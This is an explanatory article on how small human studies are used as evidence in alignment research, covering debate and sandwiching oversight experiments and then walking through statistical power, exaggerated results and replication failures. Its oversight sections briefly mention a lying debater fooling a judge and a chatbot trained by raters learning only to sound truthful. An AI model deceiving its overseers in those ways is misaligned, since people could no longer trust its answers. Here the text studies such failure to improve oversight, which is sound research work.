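# Small human-subject studies as evidence in alignment research

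## How people are used as evidence in alignment research

Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Much of its evidence comes from experiments on models alone, but some of its central questions are about people: whether they can tell a true answer from a persuasive false one, whether an explanation of a model's workings helps them, and how well they do on the tests that models take. To answer these questions, researchers recruit participants and use their answers, ratings or performance as data. These studies often have very few participants. For example, one widely cited experiment on supervising AI systems reported averages over four people per task.

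*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people could get good answers out of an unreliable chatbot. The researchers hired ten participants through the data-labeling company Surge AI, five for each of two tasks. One task used exam questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers high-school to professional subjects. The other used questions about short stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. Each participant answered 100 questions while chatting with the model, then a different 100 alone. On the exam questions, participants alone averaged 57%, the model alone reached 66% with the best prompting the researchers tried, and participants with the model averaged 75%. On the story questions, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%.

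*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) is usually cited for the finding that people and a model together beat either one alone. The paper states the result in nearly that form, then qualifies it after reanalyzing the data. On the exam questions, participants were less likely to be right when their conversation with the model ran past a single turn, and the same pattern appeared in a replication. Part of the gain may therefore come from participants answering the familiar questions themselves and accepting the model's answers to the rest. The reanalysis was exploratory, and people may simply talk longer about harder questions, so it does not settle how participants achieved the gain. But the usual summary suggests that they had learned to check the model, and accuracy figures alone cannot support that.

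### Supervising a system that knows more

The experiment concerns scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people supervise AI systems that know or can do more than they do. In 2022 no model broadly exceeded human abilities, so Bowman and colleagues adapted sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. The experimenter picks a task that the model does better than typical participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get close to expert performance using the model but without help from experts, and experts then check how close they came. Bowman and colleagues used an answer key instead of experts. On the exam questions, their participants scored well below the 90% that earlier work had estimated for specialists.

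Each average covers four people, although the researchers hired five per group, because the design requires participants who do worse than the model on their own. In each group, one participant did far better unaided than the rest (84% against an average of 57% on the exam questions) and beat the model's best result, so Bowman and colleagues excluded those two people. They list the exclusion as a limitation because it makes it harder to see cases where the model's help does nothing.

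Chatting with a model is the simplest oversight method. In debate, two experts argue for opposing answers before a less informed judge, in the hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one. Debate is usually compared with consultancy, in which one expert argues for an assigned answer. That answer is right half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a baseline in a study with 19 participants, and found that judges were right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) also used open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend.

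Whether debate works depends on the judge, and Irving and Askell (2019) made the early case for testing this experimentally in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. They suggested that debate would help a judge above some threshold of ability reach truths beyond their own knowledge, but would amplify the biases of a judge below it. Nobody knew which side of the threshold people fall on. AI systems of the time could not debate in natural language, so Irving and Askell proposed putting people in every role, which would make the question purely one of social science. They argued that machine-learning researchers lacked the training to run such experiments well.

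Irving and Askell's own trials gave them some reason for caution. In an informal debate on a question in theoretical computer science, a layperson mistook the lying debater for the honest one because of a misunderstanding that the honest debater never noticed. Irving and Askell wanted enough questions, judges and debaters to reach statistical significance, and debaters practiced enough that honesty would not win merely because the liars were clumsy. They worried most that an experiment would give a positive result for a method that doesn't work. They also thought that aligning a very advanced system might take thousands to tens of thousands of people, far more than later experiments have used.

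### Five roles

Judges are one of five kinds of participant in this literature. An experimenter who knows the right answer measures how often the judge finds it, and the result is relevant to which methods developers use in training. For example, if debate makes lying a losing strategy, developers have a reason to train models by having them debate.

Raters score or compare model outputs. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots, developers train a reward model to predict the raters' judgments, then use its scores to train the chatbot. Michael and colleagues point out that if raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the chatbot will learn only to sound truthful. Researchers also use raters to check whether a language model can do the rating instead. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers that used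 human evaluation of longer generated texts. Among the papers that reported the number of raters, the median was three.

Interpretability tools give users a display or description of what goes on inside a model. A good study shows that the tool helps users do something better, such as predict the model's next answer or find a planted flaw. An auditor who relies on the tool to clear a model needs that evidence but will seldom find it. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) estimates that 0.7% of papers include evidence from a human evaluation, though this figure is rough because it rests on keyword searches. The studies that do recruit users tend to be small. In the survey of human-AI systems in *SPHERE* (2025), five of 39 papers had more than 30 participants.

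Baseliners are people who take the same test as a model, and their score becomes the human baseline. Claims that a model has reached human level depend on this baseline, and so do some safety thresholds. According to the reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), evaluators in chemistry and biology often use expert-level performance as the measure of high competence, and this measure is noisy when the sample of experts is small. Many benchmarks have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images, and 49 of them gave one.

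Finally, some studies have workers do a job with or without AI, usually by random assignment, to measure what the AI contributes. Many researchers call these trials human uplift studies. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) is an example from software, where the size of the effect matters for forecasts of how fast AI will speed up its own development. Other trials test whether AI helps novices with laboratory work that could be misused. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who run such trials and write that the results increasingly inform decisions about deployment and regulation.

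### Why the samples are small

Expert time is expensive. One of the researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted to study lawyers but recruited law students because practicing lawyers cost too much. For studies of misuse, actual attackers will not take part for any amount of money. Even ordinary participants can be expensive to study when the task is realistic. A trial by the research group Active Site had 153 novices do laboratory work for eight weeks and cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. According to a post by an Active Site researcher, published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, skilled staff are a tighter constraint than money, because the trial took four people more than a year.

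Models also change faster than human studies can keep up. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on each new model in an afternoon, but a study of people needs new participants every time, which tempts researchers to use quicker methods. The spread of AI can also make recruitment harder. When METR (2026) repeated its trial with software developers, it found that more of them refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, though it had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

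Habit also plays a part. Researchers trained in machine learning learn to worry about the number of items (questions, tasks or model outputs) in a dataset, but much less about how many people produced the answers. The papers that Mei and colleagues reviewed fit this pattern. They had a median of 170 items and a median of three raters, and none included an advance calculation of the sample size it needed. Trials with workers, which use methods from medicine and economics, tend to be larger. The 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110.

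### Reading a judge-accuracy result

Suppose 100 people each judge one debate and 84 choose the right answer, while 100 others each judge one consultancy and 74 choose correctly. The percentages come from Michael and colleagues, but the numbers of judges are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. These 200 people are the sample. The population is everyone the researchers want to draw a conclusion about, perhaps all the people who might one day supervise an AI system this way.

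The effect size is how large the difference is, here 10 percentage points. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers often divide the difference by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out individual scores are. The result is called Cohen's d, and by convention 0.2 counts as small.

The 84% score for debate would probably change if the study were repeated with a new group of 100 judges. The standard error is the typical size of this variation between samples. For a proportion *p* from *n* independent answers, it is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives 3.7 points for debate and 4.4 for consultancy. The standard error of the difference between them is √(3.7² + 4.4²), or about 5.7 points.

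A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which here gives a range from about −1 to 21 points. Over many repeated studies, 95% of intervals built this way would contain the true difference. This one includes zero, so the data are compatible with debate giving no advantage, and equally compatible with an advantage twice the one observed.

The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one seen, if there were no true effect. Here it is about 0.08, so if the two methods were equally good, about 8 in 100 such studies would still show a gap of at least 10 points in either direction. People often misread this as an 8% chance that debate is useless. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05, so this one just misses. With 400 judges in each group and the same percentages, the standard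 error halves, the interval runs from 4 to 16 points, and the p-value falls to about 0.0005. A study's statistical power is the probability that its result will be significant, given the size of the study and the size of the effect.

This arithmetic doesn't account for differences between the sample and the population. All 19 participants in the study by Michael and colleagues were New York University employees at the time, including twelve undergraduates on its debate team and six members of the research team. A standard error describes what would happen with more people of the same kind. Here it is also calculated as if each answer came from a different person, but those 19 people judged many sessions between them.

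### Four kinds of claim

How much a small sample matters depends on what the researchers want to conclude from it.

| Claim | Example from debate | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Something can happen | A lying debater can fool an attentive judge | One clear case |
| It happens on average | Judges are right in 84% of debates | A sample that represents the population |
| One method beats another | Judges do better with debate than with consultancy | A fair comparison, with enough people to tell the difference from chance |
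| A rate lies below a limit | Liars fool judges in under 1% of debates | Enough cases to put the whole confidence interval below the limit |

Bowman and colleagues left one participant out of the exam task who had answered 84% of the questions unaided. With 100 questions, the confidence interval runs from about 77% to 91%, well above the model's best score of 66%. Unless the participant cheated, which the researchers could not fully rule out, this result establishes that a person hired as a non-expert can beat the model unaided, but not how common such people are.

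One participant's high score without the chatbot does not establish what such people score on average. The other four averaged 57%, and including the fifth raises the average to about 63%. The score also doesn't show whether the chatbot helps this participant or anyone else. The hundred questions measured one person's ability closely, but a sample of five gives almost no information about how common that ability is. Suppose a sandwiching experiment is sound only if fewer than 5% of recruits are this good. One in five is 20%, but the confidence interval for so small a count runs from about 0.5% to 72%, so the result cannot show whether the experiment meets that limit.

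Irving and Askell thought comparisons were the most promising target, because a finding that one form of debate is reliably better than another seemed to them more likely to hold for future systems than any absolute level of accuracy measured today. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a trial of a laboratory protocol on volunteers, recommends a less demanding approach that favors description over statistical power, on the grounds that regulators do not currently need a single go or no-go answer from such studies. That is sensible advice for learning how AI helps novices and where it misleads them, since close observation of a few people can reveal both.

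A non-significant result is not enough to show that a model adds little risk, because that claim requires an upper limit on the model's effect. For example, the Active Site trial found no significant effect of AI on whether novices completed all three core tasks. To conclude that the effect is too small to matter, a reader has to decide how large an effect would matter and check that the confidence interval ends below that size.

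## Calculating what a small study can detect

A researcher can calculate a study's power before recruiting anyone, using the number of answers the study will collect and an assumed true effect. Many small studies have low power.

Suppose judges choose the right answer 75% of the time with consultancy and 80% with debate. A researcher can only estimate these true accuracies from a sample. The researcher collects 100 judgments per condition, each from a different person, because repeated answers from the same people carry less information.

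### Power for two proportions

The researcher first calculates the standard error of the difference between the two conditions, which is √(0.75 × 0.25/100 + 0.80 × 0.20/100), or 5.9 percentage points. An observed gap is significant at the 0.05 level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 11.6 points here. The true gap is 5 points, so the researcher will get a significant result only if chance makes the observed gap more than twice as large as the true one.

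The next step is to find how often that happens. Over many repeated studies, the observed gaps would follow a bell-shaped normal curve centered on the true gap, which is 5/5.9 = 0.85 standard errors above zero. If Φ(x) stands for the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x, then:

- the chance of a significant result in favor of debate is Φ(0.85 − 1.96) = 13.3%
- the chance of a significant result in favor of consultancy is Φ(−0.85 − 1.96) = 0.25%

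Power is the sum of the two. Liu and Yamamoto (2026), in *How Much Should You Trust Your Power Calculation Results?*, treat the wrong-direction part as negligible for most purposes, which leaves a power of about 13%. For true proportions p₁ and p₂, a gap Δ between them and n answers per condition, the general formula is:

power ≈ Φ(Δ/SE − 1.96), where SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n)

To find the sample size for a given power, the researcher solves the same formula for n. Since 80% of a standard normal curve lies below 0.84, a study has 80% power when the true gap is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. For a 5-point gap, n = 2.80² × (0.1875 + 0.16)/0.05², or about 1,100 judgments per condition. Doubling the gap cuts the required number to about a quarter, so a 10-point gap (75% against 85%) would need about 250.

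Researchers usually aim for 80% power. *Power to Detect What?* (Giner-Sorolla, Montoya and colleagues, 2024) traces this convention to the psychologist Jacob Cohen. His intuition was that a false positive does four times as much harm to science as a false negative, so researchers who accept a 5% risk of a false positive can accept a 20% risk of a false negative. That ratio has no mathematical basis, and a researcher testing for a dangerous effect might reasonably want a lower risk of missing it.

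When the budget fixes the sample size, as it often does, the researcher can instead calculate the smallest effect the study could detect with 80% power. With 100 judgments per condition and a true accuracy of 75% for consultancy, that effect is a gap of about 15 percentage points. Giner-Sorolla and colleagues recommend that researchers with limited samples report this figure. The alternative is to pick an effect size that justifies the sample they could afford, then present the study as if they had planned it around that effect size.

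The formula only covers simple designs. For more complicated ones, *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) recommends simulation. The researcher assumes true values, simulates thousands of datasets from them, runs the planned test on each, and counts how many results are significant. In one of the paper's examples, 65% of people prefer one chatbot to another. The test detects this preference more than 80% of the time with a sample of 100 people, and about 30% of the time with a sample of 25.

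### Exaggerated and reversed results

Low power also makes the significant results misleading. In the debate example, every significant gap is at least 11.6 points, more than twice the true gap. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) proposed two measures of the problem. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates, ignoring their direction, divided by the true effect. The sign error rate is the share of significant estimates that point the wrong way.

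Both follow from the quantities above. The sign error rate is 0.25/(13.3 + 0.25), or about 1.8%. For the exaggeration ratio, let λ be the true gap in standard errors (0.85), let P₊ and P₋ be the chances of a significant result in the right and wrong directions, and let φ be the height of the normal curve. The ratio is then:

[λ(P₊ − P₋) + φ(1.96 − λ) + φ(1.96 + λ)] / [λ(P₊ + P₋)] ≈ 2.9

Studies that reach statistical significance would therefore report an average gap of about 14.5 points when the true gap is 5. The table repeats the calculation for other true gaps, again with 100 judgments per condition and 75% accuracy in consultancy.

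| True gap | Significant, right direction | Significant, wrong direction | Exaggeration ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3.6% | 1.7% | 14 |
| 5 points | 13% | 0.25% | 2.9 |
| 10 points | 43% | under 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 15 points | 81% | under 0.1% | 1.1 |

Gelman and Carlin find that exaggeration becomes a problem once power falls to about 50%, while sign errors are a serious risk only when power is very low.

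Even a sample of thousands of people can be too small in this sense. Gelman and Carlin reanalyzed a 2007 study of 2,972 Americans, in which the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time and other parents 48%. The 8-point difference was statistically significant, with a standard error of 3.3 points. But other research on the sex ratio at birth had found differences of around 1 point or less for most factors. If the true difference were 0.3 points, a significant estimate from that study would be about 25 times too large on average and would have a 40% chance of having the wrong sign.

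As that example suggests, the assumed true effect has to come from outside the study. A researcher who uses the observed effect instead is assuming that it isn't exaggerated, when the calculation is meant to reveal any exaggeration.

Some methodologists think these measures have few uses. In *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (2026), Lakens and colleagues accept them for teaching and for discussing studies that did not follow good practice, but not for designing studies. They recommend reporting the critical effect size, which is the smallest observed effect that would be significant, and testing whether an effect exceeds some minimum instead of whether it differs from zero. In a blog post, Lakens (2025) writes that Gelman himself disagrees with people who want to use the two measures routinely.

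The critical effect size is easier for readers of a small study to use than the exaggeration ratio, because it requires no guess about the true effect. In the debate example it is 11.6 points. A reader who thinks the true gap is probably smaller than that can expect any significant estimate to be too high. They can then estimate roughly how much too high by assuming a plausible true gap and calculating the exaggeration ratio.

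### The probability that a significant finding is true

So far the examples have assumed a real difference. Some significant results come from comparisons where there is none, and how many depends partly on how often researchers test ideas that are right. Ioannidis (2005), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, gave a formula for this. Let R be the ratio of real effects to null effects among the hypotheses that a field tests, and let α be the significance threshold, usually 0.05. Without bias, the probability that a significant finding is real is:

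power × R / (power × R + α)

Suppose researchers test 1,000 changes to the rules of debate. Of these, 200 change judges' accuracy by 5 points and 800 do nothing, so R is 0.25. With 100 judgments per condition, about 27 of the 200 real effects reach significance. About 40 of the 800 changes that do nothing also reach significance, because 5% of them will by chance. So 27 of the 67 significant findings, or 40%, are real. With 1,100 judgments per condition, 160 real effects reach significance alongside the same 40 false ones, and the share of significant findings that are real rises to 80%.

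Ioannidis also allowed for bias, which he defined as the share of would-be null results that researchers report as findings anyway, for example because they tried several analyses. If that share is 10%, the figure for the small studies drops from 40% to 28%, and even the figure for the large ones drops from 80% to 59%.

The formula is simple algebra, but Ioannidis's conclusion that most published findings are false depends on the values he put into it. Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that false claims are more common than many people suspect, but called his argument partly circular. They argued that his model weakens the evidence from every study so much that no study could be convincing. Ioannidis (2007) replied that his equations work with any significance threshold, and that the findings in his examples had between a 0.1% and an 85% chance of being true.

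Nobody knows R for oversight research, so the 40% above is an illustration, not an estimate. It is also an average over all results that pass the 0.05 threshold, and a result with a p-value of 0.0005 is much stronger evidence than one that barely passes. In any field, though, for a given R, a significant result from a weak study is less likely to be true than the same result from a strong one.

### Reading a null result

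With 100 judgments per condition and a true gap of 5 points, about 86% of studies would find no significant difference. A researcher who concluded from one of these studies that debate does not help would be wrong. The textbook chapter *How big a sample do I need?* describes a similar case, in which a researcher uses ten families per group to test the well-established link between reading to children and the children's vocabulary. The result is not significant (p = 0.233), most likely because the sample was too small.

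A confidence interval is more informative than a p-value. Suppose judges are right in 76 of 100 consultancies and 78 of 100 debates. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy (debate minus consultancy) runs from about −10 to 14 percentage points. These data are compatible with debate being much better than consultancy or much worse, so they provide very little evidence about which method is better. The p-value of about 0.74 doesn't show this range, and readers could mistake it for strong evidence that the two methods are equally good.

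A researcher can use an equivalence test to show that two methods are about equally good. If the smallest difference that would matter is 5 points, the researcher tests whether the data rule out a gap that large in favor of either method. With a 5% error rate on each side, this is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −5 and 5. In the example, that interval runs from about −8 to 12, so the researcher cannot claim equivalence.

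Showing that two methods are equally accurate takes a large sample. If both had a true accuracy of 75%, the researcher would need about 1,300 judgments per condition for an 80% chance of passing this test, slightly more than it takes to detect a real 5-point gap. So a small study that finds "no difference" has almost never shown that the difference is small.

### Rare outcomes

Researchers sometimes want to show that a failure is rare, and a small study may record no failures. Suppose ten people use an oversight method and none of them approves a dangerous output. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)¹⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%, so the result does not rule out a true failure rate as high as that. This is a one-sided 95% limit; the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval is about 31%.

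By the same calculation, a researcher needs 299 independent trials without a failure to put the upper limit below 1%. One failure raises that requirement to about 473. When there are no failures and more than about 30 trials, the upper limit is approximately 3 divided by the number of trials. Small samples are also bad at revealing that a failure exists. If a failure affects one person in 20, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten participants will show it.

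Comparing two rare rates takes far more people. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI support. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. The rate was 12% lower with AI (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76 without it), but the p-value was 0.41.

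According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the groups had 53,043 and 52,872 women. The reported rates imply roughly 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other. The comparison depends far more on those 175 or so cases than on the 106,000 women. If AI support cuts interval cancers by 12%, a trial of this size has about a 13% chance of detecting the reduction, the same power as the debate experiment with 200 judgments. Reaching 80% power would take nearly 600,000 women in each group.

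The trial still supported a useful conclusion because its designers had chosen a question they could answer with its data. They tested whether AI support was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance, in this case 20%. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Since 1.18 is below 1.20, the data rule out an increase of 20% or more. They do not establish a decrease, because the interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Even so, ecancer, a cancer news site, reported that AI support "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening.

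The same trial found a clearer difference in a more common outcome. Of the women who turned out to have cancer, screening caught 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, a significant difference (p = 0.031). Researchers who study rare failures can sometimes measure a more frequent event closely related to the failure, but they then have to argue that an improvement in one means an improvement in the other.

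### How often researchers calculate power

These calculations take minutes, but few researchers in fields close to alignment report them. Card and colleagues examined papers from EMNLP 2019, a major conference on language processing, and found 97 experiments in which people evaluated models. Only 24% reported any significance test. Among all the papers they surveyed, they found one power analysis, and it gave too little detail for them to tell how it was done.

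Card and colleagues then simulated experiments with the most common design, three raters and 100 items, using the variation between raters and items in several existing datasets. They found that most would be underpowered unless one model beat the other by at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.8 points on a five-point rating scale. Even with unusually consistent raters, detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items took ten or more raters per item.

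Research on human-robot interaction does little better. In *Have I Got the Power?*, Bartlett, Edmunds and colleagues (2022) checked two conferences from 2019 and 2020 and found 68 papers that reported experiments with people. Five reported a power analysis, and only three of those had done it before collecting data. Bartlett and colleagues ask researchers to report their studies' power and word their conclusions to match. They do not want journals to reject every underpowered study, since some groups of people are hard to recruit and an early study can justify a larger one.

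Evaluations of language models show little sign of improvement since then. The 2026 review by Mei and colleagues found no advance power analyses. Political scientists who register their studies in advance give more attention to sample size, but often without a clear basis. Liu and Yamamoto looked at 580 studies from 2024 whose registrations gave some reason for the sample size. In 246, the researchers did not explain where their assumptions came from, in 166 they cited cost or other practical limits, and in 84 they took the expected effect from a pilot or an earlier study.

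### Why a pilot is a poor source for the effect size

A pilot is usually too small to estimate the effect size for planning a larger study. Suppose the researcher in the debate example treats the 100 judgments per condition as a pilot. The true gap is 5 points, with a standard error of 5.9. In about one pilot in five, the observed gap will be 10 points or more. In another one in five, debate will do no better than consultancy.

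If the true gap is 5 points but a pilot shows 10, a researcher will calculate that the full study needs about 250 judgments per condition, which gives only 27% power to detect the true gap. If the pilot shows 2 points, the researcher will calculate that the study needs about 7,000 per condition and probably give up. The required sample is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a modest error in the pilot's estimate can make the planned sample far too small or far too large.

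Selection makes this worse, because researchers tend to plan a full study only when the pilot looks promising, and promising pilots are disproportionately the ones that overestimated the effect. Liu and Yamamoto point out that this practice also makes the pilot's result nearly irrelevant to the plan. Suppose researchers go ahead only if the pilot effect is between one and two standard errors from zero. For 80% power, the formula will always give a sample size about two to eight times the pilot's, a range they could have worked out before collecting any data.

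The same rule also leads researchers to abandon real effects. Liu and Yamamoto consider a pilot with 100 participants and a true effect of a quarter of a standard deviation. They give a 50% chance that the estimate falls below one standard error and the researcher abandons the project. The mean and variance they state imply a chance of about 40%, which is still a high risk for a pilot.

Card and colleagues note that power calculated from a study's own observed effect only restates the p-value. For example, a study with a p-value of 0.05 will appear to have had about 50% power, whatever its sample size. The calculation therefore cannot help a reader decide whether a null result came from a small sample or from the absence of an effect.

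Liu and Yamamoto recommend choosing the effect size on practical grounds, not from a pilot, and using pilots for purposes such as estimating how much individual scores vary. For applied research, Giner-Sorolla and colleagues similarly suggest using the smallest effect that would make a method worth the resources it takes. Debate takes more time and effort than consultancy, so a developer might decide that it has to improve accuracy by at least 5 points to be worth using. A study designed to detect that improvement would need 1,100 judgments per condition.

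Gelman and Carlin warn that an effect large enough to matter may be larger than the true effect. If a researcher plans a study to detect a 15-point gap and the true gap is 5 points, the study will have about 13% power. Missing the smaller gap does little harm if gaps that size are unimportant. But if the study reaches significance, its estimate will be about three times too large, and a developer could adopt debate for a benefit it does not have.

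## Setting expectations from replications in psychology and neuroimaging

A replication repeats an earlier study with new data to see whether the result recurs. Statistically significant results from small studies tend to overstate the true effect, so many should shrink or disappear in larger replications. Since 2011, researchers in psychology and neighboring fields have tried to replicate several hundred published findings. Roughly half replicated, and the effects in the new studies were on average half their original size or less.

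### Four replication projects

*Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported replications of 100 studies from the 2008 issues of three leading psychology journals. Each team used the original materials where it could, asked the original authors to review its plan, and registered the plan publicly before collecting data. Of the 97 studies that had originally reported an effect, 35 (36%) gave a significant result in the same direction when replicated. If all 97 effects had been real and accurately measured, the researchers would have expected about 89.

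The average effect fell from a correlation of 0.40 to 0.20. A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities vary together, from 0 for no linear relation to 1 or −1 for a perfect one. In a comparison of two groups of equal size, r values of 0.40 and 0.20 correspond to Cohen's d values of about 0.9 and 0.4.

*Many Labs 2* (2018) repeated fewer findings but tested each one many times. It ran 28 experiments, each in about 60 groups of participants, with 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories in total. Fifteen effects (54%) replicated, and the median Cohen's d fell from 0.60 to 0.15. Chance explains little of this, because the samples were so large that 14 of the 28 effects still passed at a threshold of p < 0.0001.

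Camerer, Dreber Almenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, repeated 21 experiments from those two journals, with samples about five times larger than the originals. Thirteen replicated (62%), and the average effect was about half the original size. They estimated that 67% of the original findings were true and that the effects in those findings were 71% of the size first reported. If the false findings have no effect at all, the expected average is 0.67 × 0.71, or 48% of the original, which matches the result.

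The newest and largest set comes from SCORE, a program of the US defense research agency DARPA that involved 865 researchers (Center for Open Science, *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility*, 2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports the program's replications of 274 claims from 164 papers, published between 2009 and 2018 in fields from economics to education. Counted by paper, 49% replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Some replications reused existing datasets. Among those that collected new data, as an alignment experiment would, the success rate was similar (48%), and the median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

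| Project | Findings repeated | Replicated | Original effect | Effect in the repeat | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 97 | 36% | mean r 0.40 | 0.20 | 49% |
| *Many Labs 2* | 28 | 54% | median d 0.60 | 0.15 | 25% |
| Camerer and colleagues | 21 | 62% | not given | not given | about 50% |
| Tyner and colleagues | 164 papers | 49% | median r 0.25 | 0.10 | about 40% |

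In all four success rates, a repeat counts as successful if its result is significant and in the original direction. Tyner and colleagues also applied 12 other criteria to their data, and the success rate across all 13 ranged from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling each original result with its repeat, which uses the original study as evidence for its own result. The lowest came from checking whether the original effect lay inside the repeat's confidence interval, a test that a repeat fails if it finds a real but much smaller effect.

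A replication can also miss a small but real effect. The replications in SCORE had a median power of 99.6%, but that figure assumes that the original effect sizes were accurate. If the true correlation is 0.10, a replication with SCORE's median sample size of 545 has only about 65% power, so it would miss the effect about a third of the time.

### Why some findings fail

When a replication fails, researchers often disagree about whether it was the same study as the original. The blog Replication Index cites Gilbert and colleagues (2016) among those who attribute failures to false negatives and to the difficulty of repeating studies faithfully. A replication may use different participants, translate the materials or run online instead of in a laboratory, and any of these changes could remove an effect.

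*Many Labs 2* directly tests part of this reply. If an effect failed to replicate because it exists only in some populations, it should appear in some of the 60 or so groups and not in others. Only one of the effects near zero overall varied significantly between groups, and most of the effects that did vary were among the largest. Results differed little between laboratory and online participants, or between Western and less Western cultures. A change of population is therefore a weak explanation for most of these failures. A change of procedure could still explain them, because every group followed the same protocol and a flaw in it would have affected all of them.

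The Open Science Collaboration found that the strength of the original evidence strongly predicted whether a study replicated, while the expertise of the original and replicating teams made little difference.

| Original study | Replicated |
|---|---|
| p-value below 0.001 | 20 of 32 (63%) |
| p-value from 0.001 to 0.02 | 6 of 31 (19%) |
| p-value from 0.02 to 0.04 | 6 of 23 (26%) |
| p-value above 0.04 | 2 of 11 (18%) |
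| Main or simple effect | 23 of 49 (47%) |
| Interaction | 8 of 37 (22%) |
| Cognitive psychology | 21 of 42 (50%) |
| Social psychology | 14 of 55 (25%) |

In this small set, the success rate dropped sharply for p-values above 0.001, and a finding with a p-value of 0.01 did no better than one with a p-value of 0.04. The paper gives a success rate of 41% for all p-values below 0.02, which suggests a more gradual decline because it includes the values below 0.001.

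An interaction occurs when the effect of one thing depends on another, such as when a rule change helps novice judges but not experienced ones. Interactions are hard to estimate because estimating one means comparing two differences, each with its own error. If half the judges are novices, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' gains is twice that of the overall gain. Detecting an interaction as large as the overall gain therefore takes four times as many people.

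### Correlations in brain imaging

In neuroscience, *Power failure* (Button, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2013) had already concluded that average statistical power was very low, with a median of 21% across 730 studies from 49 meta-analyses. At 21% power, only about one in five exact repeats of the same size would reach significance, even when the effect is real. Significant results would also overstate the true effect by a factor of about 2.2 on average, close to the shrinkage in the psychology replications.

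Some brain-imaging studies also reported correlations too high to be plausible. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) examined studies that linked personality to brain activity and often reported correlations above 0.8. The studies used fMRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Because of measurement error, the correlation between two measures should not exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities (the share of variation in each measure that is not error), apart from chance. With reliabilities of 0.8 for a questionnaire and 0.7 for a brain measure, the ceiling is about 0.75.

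Vul and colleagues blamed inflated correlations on a circular analysis. A researcher correlates personality with activity at thousands of points in the brain, keeps the points where the correlation is strongest, and reports the average correlation at those points. That average is too high because the correlations at the selected points are strong partly by chance. An alignment researcher would make the same mistake by selecting the question categories in which debate helped judges most and reporting the gain in those categories as the benefit of debate. Measuring the gain on new questions from the same categories would remove the circularity.

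Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but thought the main cause was small samples combined with strict significance thresholds. With 20 people and a threshold of 0.001, only correlations of at least 0.68 are significant, so every reported correlation will be large even if the true one is small. With 200 people, the cutoff is 0.23. A stricter threshold reduces false positives, but in a small study it also makes the estimates that pass it more exaggerated.

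*Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues, 2022) estimated the correlations between brain measures and traits such as cognitive ability, using three datasets with about 50,000 people in total. The median brain-imaging study at the time had about 25 people. In the dataset the paper analyzed most closely, with 3,928 children, the median correlation was 0.01, and the largest that held up in new data was 0.16.

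With 25 participants, the 99% confidence interval for a correlation is the estimate plus or minus 0.52, so two careful teams could report opposite findings. Significant correlations replicated about 5% of the time in samples below 500 and 25% of the time with 1,964 people. Only the strongest 1% of correlations exceeded 0.06. To detect a correlation of that size with 80% power, a study needs about 2,200 people, or 9,500 if the researcher corrects the significance threshold for the number of brain measures tested.

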